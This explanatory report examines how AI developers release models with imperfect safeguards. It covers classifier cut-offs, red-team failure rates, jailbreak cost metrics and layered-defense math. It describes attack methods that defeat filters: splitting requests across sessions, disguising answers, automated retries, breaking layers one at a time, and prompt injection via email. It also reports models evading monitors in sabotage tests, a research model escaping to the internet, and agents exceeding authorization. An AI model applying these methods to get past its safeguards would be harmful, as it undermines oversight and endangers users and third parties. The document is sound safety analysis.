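# How AI developers decide to launch products whose safeguards will sometimes fail

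## Why products are released with safeguards that are known to fail

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to large language models, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a user's computer. Some of these abilities can be misused. A model that can help a microbiologist plan an experiment may also help someone make a weapon, and one that can find security flaws for a bank could also find them for a thief. Developers therefore use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm in use. These range from training the model to refuse certain requests to checking who the customer is.

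These safeguards sometimes fail. The developers know this and say so in print, but they release the products anyway. Deciding to launch therefore means deciding how much failure to tolerate, what kinds to tolerate, and how to repair failures afterwards.

### Safeguards and how they fail

In refusal training, the developer teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Developers also use real-time classifiers, which are models that label the user's request, the main model's answer or the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) as harmful or harmless. If the label is "harmful", the system can block the answer before the user sees it. Offline monitoring checks conversations afterwards, which is too late to stop an answer but lets the developer ban an account or notice a new method of attack.

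Other safeguards depend more on who the customer is than on what they request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted before the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model, describes the two common ones, account checks and restricted access. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and OpenAI at first allows only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

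All of these safeguards make mistakes. A classifier can let harmful content through (a false negative) or block harmless content (a false positive). An account check can rate a dangerous customer as safe.

Attackers look for such mistakes. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful questions in a domain, because an attacker who has one can use it for one question after another. The threats in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include users who split a harmful project into permissible steps across sessions and accounts, which defeats a filter that checks one exchange at a time. They also include people who take over trusted accounts, which defeats the identity check.

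Sometimes the safeguard is absent, as when a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs it without a classifier or monitor. In other cases the developer has left a gap on purpose. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, under a standard it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The new measures for users of the model cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even for these weapons, Anthropic did not aim to stop jailbreaks that fall short of universal, or to withhold single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. A jailbreak that extracts one such fact would look like a failure to most people, but Anthropic did not set out to prevent it.

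AI developers usually address the weaknesses of individual safeguards with defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes the idea from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, and acknowledges that each safeguard has gaps.

### What developers admit

When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections, it wrote that "we expect that new jailbreaks will be discovered", and it planned to make jailbreaks harder, detect the ones that happen, and improve the defenses each time. In January 2026 it wrote that "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses", in an announcement that reported good test results for its newest classifiers. Testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on them and had found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal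 jailbreak.

OpenAI has been as direct. Its Atlas browser includes an agent, a model that clicks and types on the user's behalf. Customers already had the agent when OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described one class of attack on it as "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra was released, disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, and that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. Two months before it was published, a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*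 noted that the company did not claim its isolated computing environments were impossible to breach.

A company that says only that no defense is perfect commits itself to very little, since no later event could prove it wrong. The disclosure about evading monitors is more informative because it names a particular safeguard, a condition under which it fails and a direction of change.

### Why they do not wait for better safeguards

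One reason is that attackers adapt. Anthropic's first classifiers judged a user's input and the model's output separately. Testers working with the company's knowledge learned to get past them by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent by itself. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads both sides of the exchange together, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in human testing. The company expects attackers to develop further strategies that nobody has yet identified. A perfect score on a safeguard test therefore shows only that the safeguard stopped the attacks someone thought to try. This is a good argument against waiting for a perfect safeguard, but a much weaker one against testing for another month.

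Stricter filters also block more legitimate requests. A filter that blocked every chemistry question would catch every question about chemical weapons, but it would make the product useless to chemists. On OpenAI's tests of biology requests, GPT-6 Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrongly refused 2.2% of benign requests, up from 1.1%. Better training can improve both measures at once, and OpenAI reports that Astra did so on its broader safety tests. But with any given set of techniques, a developer has to choose between blocking more harmful requests and refusing fewer legitimate ones. OpenAI warned customers before the launch that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

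Harmful and harmless requests are hard to separate because many requests are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both good and bad ends. Anthropic's written rules for its classifiers allow help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A great deal of ordinary chemistry lies between those two. The overlap is greater in cybersecurity, because a defender may have to exploit a flaw to find out whether it is serious. A developer can add a safety margin, in which a classifier deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones, but most people whose requests fall within that margin are doing nothing wrong.

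OpenAI also argues that releasing models makes later ones safer. In its view, AI advances through a series of gradually more useful systems, and a developer learns how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This argument holds as long as the failures are small enough to learn from. A developer can learn from a jailbreak that produces something embarrassing with little harm done, which isn't true of a jailbreak that contributes to an epidemic. OpenAI partly concedes this, saying that it may encounter models whose risks are unacceptable even relative to their benefits, and that it might limit these to trusted users or secure settings. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in releasing its products, which doesn't refute the argument but is a reason to ask for evidence.

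Developers sometimes delay a release to improve its safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, and it later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. In both cases, OpenAI was waiting for safeguards that were good enough by its own rules.

### From capability test to repair

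Developers follow seven steps: they test the product's capabilities, test its safeguards, assess the safeguards' combined protection, estimate the harm, decide whether the safeguards are good enough, release the product and make repairs. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake carries through to the end.

The capability test measures what the model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards. The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its published safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer then takes a list of the protections the model needs to the next step. The result can be uncertain. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model required ASL-3 protections, and it applied them as a precaution.

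The developer then red-teams the safeguards, meaning that people or AI systems try to break them. This yields a failure rate for each safeguard under specific test conditions: which attacks were used, how many attempts were made, and which other safeguards were running. These conditions matter as much as the rate. For instance, OpenAI's jailbreak tests on Astra target the model without the safeguards that surround it in production, so they measure only one layer of the product's protection.

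To estimate how many attacks will get past all of its safeguards, the developer has to know whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks. Suppose that two safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same attacks, one in ten still does. OpenAI trains its models' refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same attacks.

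How much harm a safeguard failure causes depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI is "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer" because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If that is right, a safeguard that fails now and then is still largely effective, since the attacker will run into blocks and bans along the way. If one good answer were enough, a low failure rate would be much less reassuring. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic found that a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some jailbreaking methods. The drop varied by method, and Anthropic took this as a sign that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce performance less.

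The estimate of harm tells the developer the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place. A developer may also consider marginal risk, the risk its product adds to what already exists, including rivals' products. It must then decide whether to accept the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires risks to be "sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. By November 2026, OpenAI was also requiring one safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees and another before public release, so the company now decides whether to accept the risk more than once for each model.

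Developers can explain why they accept imperfect safeguards in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outsiders usually see only the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. For Astra, the advisory group and the leadership used an internal Safeguards Report, and the system card contains a public summary that leaves out details that might help attackers. Readers of the card can see many test results and the final verdict, but less of the argument connecting them.

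Releasing a product exposes its safeguards to people the developer did not choose, using methods it did not foresee. The developer learns about failures from flagged conversations, tips from partners, and reports through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. It then uses this evidence to build new defenses. Anthropic, for example, generates artificial jailbreaks that resemble a newly discovered one and trains a new classifier on them. The new classifier also has a failure rate, so the developer has to repeat the safeguard test.

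### What counts as a failure

A failure rate also depends on the type of danger. In deliberate misuse, the user is the attacker and wants the model to help. In prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the user's AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that, while summarizing a user's unread mail, obeys a planted message and forwards the user's tax documents to a stranger. A model may also take an unauthorized action without any attacker involved. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised a third party's systems during a cybersecurity test, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

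OpenAI's failure rates for Astra are easy to confuse because they measure different things. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5% of hostile requests and did not refuse the other 8.5%. OpenAI also tested a version with safeguards switched on against 1,810 prompt injection attacks curated by the security firm Gray Swan. The estimated success rate was again 8.5%, but here it meant the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. In simulated office work with no attacker present, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases under its default instructions.

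The three numbers also translate into harm differently. A misuser can retry, but each attempt risks a ban, and the damage depends on whether one of a small number of dangerous people gets far enough. Someone who plants a prompt injection doesn't need an account with the developer, so they don't risk a ban. The same text can reach every agent that visits the page, and the damage depends on what each user has allowed the agent to access. Unauthorized actions increase with the amount of work people give agents, but multiplying the 3.0% by the number of tasks would not give a reliable estimate, because OpenAI used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions in those tests to provoke mistakes.

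## Measuring how often a filter fails

A classifier's failure rates are easy to define but hard to measure, because the people it has to stop are rare and search for its weak spots.

### The cut-off

A classifier scores each request or answer by how harmful it looks, and the system blocks anything that scores at or above a cut-off chosen by the developer. The miss rate is the share of harmful content that scores below the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless content that scores at or above it. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. To reduce both at once, the developer needs a classifier that better separates the scores of harmful and harmless content.

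Developers often fix the false-alarm rate first and accept the miss rate that results. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set the cut-offs of most of the classifiers they compared so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This keeps the comparison fair, since any classifier can catch more attacks by refusing more conversations overall.

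Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter misses 1 in 1,000 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. Each day, the filter lets through one of the 1,000 harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones.

The filter blocks about 6,000 requests a day, and five out of six of them are harmless, even though it wrongly blocks only one harmless request in 2,000. This happens because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. A developer that banned every user whose request was blocked would mostly ban people whose requests were harmless.

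Suppose that a stricter cut-off would halve the misses and double the false alarms. It would stop one more harmful request every two days and block another 5,000 harmless requests every day, or 10,000 for each harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful request would have led to. If it was a real step towards a biological weapon, stopping it is probably worth annoying 10,000 customers.

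A developer can estimate a filter's false-alarm rate more accurately than its miss rate. To estimate the false-alarm rate, it can run the filter on ordinary traffic and have people read a sample of what the filter blocks. But a random sample of the requests that get through will almost never include the one harmful request among almost 10 million. Developers therefore estimate the miss rate by attacking the filter themselves or paying others to do it, so that estimate reflects the testers' attacks rather than real customers' requests.

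### The safety margin

A developer adds a safety margin by lowering the cut-off. Anthropic does this for cybersecurity, where it sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), which professionals also do when testing a client's systems. Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, is more often defensive. Benign use includes debugging and installing patches. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic wants to block the prohibited and high-risk requests and would rather allow most of the others.

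Anthropic sets the cut-off below the border between high-risk and low-risk requests, because a cut-off exactly at the border would let through every high-risk request that scored slightly too low. As a result, the classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. The gap between the border and the cut-off is the safety margin, which Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. A high false-alarm rate can therefore come from a cautious developer as well as from a poor classifier.

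False alarms also affect some users far more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. When Fable 5's safeguards refused a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the two models together scored 93.18%. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, so the safeguards must have refused more than a third of the questions. A service could refuse scientists this often and still report a tiny overall refusal rate if few of its users ask such questions.

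LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compares 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of 61 routine analyses adapted from published research, and between 1% and 62% of 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. At least one combination therefore let almost every hazardous task through. Because these tasks hid their hazards, they test whether a model recognizes danger more than whether it withstands an attack.

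Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December 2026 that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests it answers. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refuses everything would rank first. The index still gives more weight to refusals. Any single score of this kind depends on how its designers weigh answering a harmful request against refusing a harmless one, and a chemistry department and a biosecurity agency would probably choose different weights.

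### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for which content is allowed and which is forbidden. Language models then use these rules to generate artificial examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. If the rules change, the company can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

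The first version, from 2025, checked inputs and outputs separately. According to Anthropic, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In the example of 10 million requests a day, the higher refusal rate would mean about 38,000 more harmless requests refused.

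Anthropic also invited the public to break this version by getting answers to eight forbidden questions. A total of 339 people passed the first question, but only four passed all eight, and each of them needed at least an estimated 33 hours. The number of people who beat the filter therefore depends on whether an attacker needs one forbidden answer or all eight. Passing all eight did not require a universal jailbreak, because a person could use a different method for each question, and Anthropic's later summary counts only one universal jailbreak.

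The version that Anthropic announced in January 2026 works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The main model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Its score is a running average over recent text, which keeps a single odd word from triggering it. When the score passes the first cut-off, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which evaluates the user's request and the model's answer together. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45.

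The two stages can use very different cut-offs. A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so Anthropic can tolerate many of them. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the external classifier were more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks.

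The researchers compared this system with three earlier designs. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused | Compute for the filter (oldest design = 100) |
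|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newest system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, a large saving that is easy to verify. Refusals also fell, though the new design seems to explain little of the drop. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop by comparing the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but the researchers' own build of the older design already refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% counts every query the system flagged, including harmful ones, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%.

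The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the system were as easy to break as the oldest design, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. As further evidence of improvement, testers found four attacks that got the oldest design to answer all eight questions, and none that did so with the newest. But the newest design received the fewest attempts of the four designs.

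### What happens when attackers retry

A per-attempt success rate understates the risk from an attacker who can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At the first Constitutional Classifiers' 4.4% success rate for attacks, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, and about 89% in 50.

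Retrying is also easy to automate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how an AI system refused to give a lethal recipe to testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The testers then used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them the recipe.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break many models, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of one from November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had carried an independent 2.8% chance, a person who sent 100 of them would have had a 94% chance of at least one success. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some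 of the others probably gave up after a few messages.

Most people seem to find no method that works, while a minority find one and use it repeatedly. The formula exaggerates the danger of retrying for people without a working method. The average success rate is far too low for those who have one, since their next attempt will probably work. To predict how often its filter will fail in use, a developer therefore has to estimate how many people will find a working method and how quickly it will spread, because the average over all attempts doesn't measure either.

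### What zero failures can show

A filter that blocks every attack in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance that the filter blocks all of *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures in *n* attacks can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the filter blocks all of a thousand attacks, the tester can say the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million attacks without a failure.

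Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four companies' models in *AI Security Leaderboard*, using tests they ran in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They built attacks from 67 publicly known or newly written components, choosing the components at random for 1,000 attacks and with an experienced tester's guidance for 500. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

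Neither random selection nor the guided attacks found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Random selection found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the guided attacks found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and an attacker needs only one combination that works as a universal jailbreak. There may well be none, but testing 1,000 random combinations without a success can't rule out about 300,000 of them. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%.

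The rule of three also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out a potentially more powerful kind of attack, which adapts to the target's responses. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood the tested attacks. Similarly, no attack in Anthropic's bounty program got detailed answers to all eight questions from the design with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

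With hundreds of thousands of answers to check, another AI model usually judges which attacks succeeded. FAR.AI's automated graders agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample of 600 answers. They wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes (33% in biology). The grader is itself a classifier with a cut-off, and each success it misses lowers the filter's measured failure rate. These misses probably don't explain the clean results here, because the human reviewers also found no successful jailbreaks among 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models. But the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

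The filter that testers attack may also differ from the one that customers use. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its biology test changed from day to day, and takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying their models' safeguards. A model can also have different safeguards on different platforms or for different kinds of customer. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore asks developers to report on each major configuration separately.

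Testing a model alone can give a very different idea of a product's safety than testing it with the product's other safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the hostile requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which leave out the safeguards around the model. FAR.AI attacked the same model through OpenAI's commercial service, where an attack also had to get past other filters, and found no universal jailbreak. The results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things.

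### Attempts, hours and dollars

Testers report a safeguard's strength in three main units: the attacker's success rate per attempt, the hours an expert needs to break the safeguard, and the money an attacker has to spend. Nobody has a reliable way to convert one unit into another.

Gray Swan uses the success rate per attempt for its standing benchmarks, which cover 54 models. Attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, two of the newest models. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. In the November contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. This measure suits comparisons between models because every model can face the same attacks. But it counts a single bad answer as a success, so a model can have a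 rate above zero without having a universal jailbreak.

AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, but also found that the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse had risen about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies, who heads the institute's red team, put the two times at 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The latest published time is from May 2026, when The Star reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

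The six hours concern hacking and the seven hours concern biology, so the two figures don't show that progress has stopped. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer can therefore report a real improvement in the area it worked on while the rest of the product stays about as easy to break as before.

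The hours needed to break a filter also depend on who is attacking it. AISI's testers are professionals who have worked with most of the leading developers for two years. The people who got past all eight of Anthropic's questions needed at least 33 hours, and the one high-risk vulnerability in its newest classifiers took 30 hours to find. These figures suggest that breaking a strong filter takes even a skilled person several days, but they don't show that Anthropic's filters are four or five times stronger than the model that lasted seven hours. An attacker also has to find a method only once, and anyone who receives it can then use it with almost no effort.

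FAR.AI measures in dollars how hard a model is to break, so readers can compare the result with the money an attacker might have. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while an attacker would probably need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 overall and $24 in cybersecurity.

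These prices are averages, which the researchers calculated by dividing what they spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker who wants just one, and has to find it and confirm that it works reliably, would pay more. Timm and colleagues estimate that such an attacker would pay $206 instead of $24 to break Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, and between $307 and $581 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro in the four domains where random selection found a universal jailbreak, which exclude biology. An attacker who skips the cheap first screening would pay up to $6,200 for Gemini in those four domains. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the prices because it stays the same under every method the researchers tried.

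The $14,000 figure is a lower bound calculated with the rule of three, and it depends mainly on how much the researchers tested. The same figure, $14,200 before rounding, appears for every combination of model and domain in which random selection found no successful attack, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More testing without a success would have raised it, even if the safeguards had stayed the same. It also assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and chooses attacks at random.

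Expertise considerably lowers the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the experienced tester's attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The tester had not tailored the attacks to either model. For these two models, an estimate based on random search is therefore a poor guide to what a knowledgeable attacker would have to pay.

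None of these units measures the quality of the answers. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help someone build a weapon. Its figures measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards, and the resulting harm needs a separate estimate.

The differences between companies seem to come mostly from how much work they put into safeguards. In AISI's data, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the improvement to investment. FAR.AI credits the strength of the two best models to more than a year of work on layered defenses. Even the weaker models did better in biology, where developers have concentrated their effort, and random selection found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four.

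## Combining safeguards, and what happens when one is missing

A second or third safeguard adds little protection if it fails on the same attacks as the first, and none if it is switched off.

### Origins in nuclear safety

Defense in depth became a basic principle of nuclear engineering in the mid-twentieth century. In a typical reactor, metal tubes seal in the radioactive fuel, a thick steel vessel holds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Radioactive material from the fuel reaches the public only if it gets through all three.

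The best-known image of combined safeguards comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in complex systems. In his "Swiss cheese" model, from the 1990s, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason also distinguished active failures, such as an operator's slip, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses created earlier by designers or managers that may go unnoticed for years. A setting that turns off a filter for some users is a latent condition that does no harm until one of those users is someone the filter was meant to stop or protect.

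Safeguards fail together more often than they would by chance when one event can damage several of them. In 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant had more than a dozen, but having so many gave little protection because the same wave could reach nearly all of them.

### How shared failures add up

If three layers of protection each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

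Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and a fifth of each layer's misses are attacks that all three miss. These shared misses make up 2% of all attacks. Each layer misses the other 8% independently, so all three layers miss the same attack this way only about 0.05% of the time. The combined miss rate is therefore about 2%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% rate of three fully independent layers.

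Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure and calculate it with a simple formula:

combined miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here *p* is the miss rate of each layer, *n* is the number of layers, and β is the fraction of each layer's misses that all layers share. The first term covers the shared misses and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. The table gives the combined miss rate for layers that each miss 10% of attacks.

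| Share of misses in common (β) | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 1.40% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 2.64% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With three layers, an overlap of 1% doubles the combined miss rate. The more miss rates a developer multiplies together, the less overlap it takes to make the result badly wrong. A developer who claims that several mediocre filters add up to an excellent one therefore needs strong evidence that the filters fail independently.

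Once the overlap (β) reaches 20%, a fourth layer is nearly useless, lowering the combined miss rate only from 2.05% to 2.00%. Halving the overlap would cut that rate to about 1.1%, and halving each layer's own miss rate would cut it to about 1.0%. A developer in this position should improve its existing layers or make them more different from each other before adding another of the same kind.

The formula is a simplification, because real layers have different miss rates and some attacks get past two layers out of three. A developer can avoid some of the formula's assumptions by testing its second filter on the attacks that get past the first. If the first filter misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 30% of those, the pair misses 3%, even if the second filter misses only 10% of attacks in general.

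### Why AI safeguards fail together

Safeguards from one developer often share training data. Anthropic, for example, trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from its written rules. If the rules omit a dangerous technique, or the examples rarely show a certain way of disguising a request, every classifier trained on them is likely to have the same gap.

Safeguards may share a base model. Refusal training and a probe that reads the main model's activations both work only if that model recognizes that a request is harmful, so a disguised request that fools the model may get past both. A separate classifier offers more protection, but if the developer built it from a smaller model in the same family, it probably learned from much of the same text.

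Safeguards can also miss harm because of where they are applied. If a harmful project is split across many sessions, adding another filter that checks one exchange at a time won't help, but monitoring the whole account might.

Attackers can get past layered safeguards in far fewer attempts by working on one layer at a time. Suppose there are three layers, and one in 100 variations of an attack gets past any given layer. An attacker who has to beat all three at once needs about a million attempts on average. If the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt, and can solve each layer without undoing the earlier solutions, about 300 attempts are enough. Researchers have broken layered filters stage by stage like this. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt, and by watching for accounts that are blocked many times.

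Offline monitoring for jailbreaks has proved less useful than Anthropic expected. The company included it in its plans for ASL-3, the stronger protections it introduced in May 2025, to find jailbreaks in real use. By its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" this measure because the results were not actionable enough. A list of safeguards can therefore include layers that add little protection.

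### Evidence that different safeguards catch different attacks

Some safeguards seem to fail on different attacks, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they compared the errors of activation probes and external classifiers. This makes sense because an attacker can disguise the text that an external classifier reads, but the main model still has to work out what the text means to give a useful answer, and the probe may detect that meaning in the model's activations.

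The direct comparison of errors is better evidence of the benefit than the red-teaming totals, which are inconclusive. Even if the design with a probe were as easy to break as two external classifiers in sequence, testers would have found at most one high-risk vulnerability in it about half the time.

Refusal training and classifiers also seem to have different weaknesses. According to Anthropic, many publicly known universal jailbreaks defeat the refusals of most current models. But as of February 2026, the company knew of no public universal jailbreak that defeated a model protected by the upgraded classifiers it had launched nine months earlier. So most of the methods that beat refusals evidently fail against the classifiers. Anthropic had learned of some that beat both, through its bug bounty and outside testers, and it admitted that finding no jailbreaks in private forums might only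 mean that its investigators had not got into those forums.

The way a developer connects two filters also affects how many attacks get through. In Anthropic's newest design, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches it. If each stage missed 10% of the attacks that reached it, the pair would miss 19%. Two independent filters with the same miss rate would miss only 1% if each could block an attack alone. Anthropic sets the probe's cut-off low so that it should miss few attacks, but the pair can never miss fewer than the probe does.

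### When some traffic goes around the filter

A filter can't stop a request that never reaches it. Suppose 1% of traffic bypasses a filter, harmful requests are as common in that 1% as in the rest, and there is no other safeguard. If the filter misses one in 1,000 of the harmful requests it checks, about 1.1% of all harmful requests get through. A perfect filter would only reduce that to 1%.

The risk from a bypass depends on its share of harmful requests, not its share of all traffic. A bypass with 1% of the traffic carries about 9% of harmful requests if they are ten times as common there as elsewhere, but about 0.1% if they are only a tenth as common. A developer can therefore exempt some people from its filter if it chooses them carefully enough.

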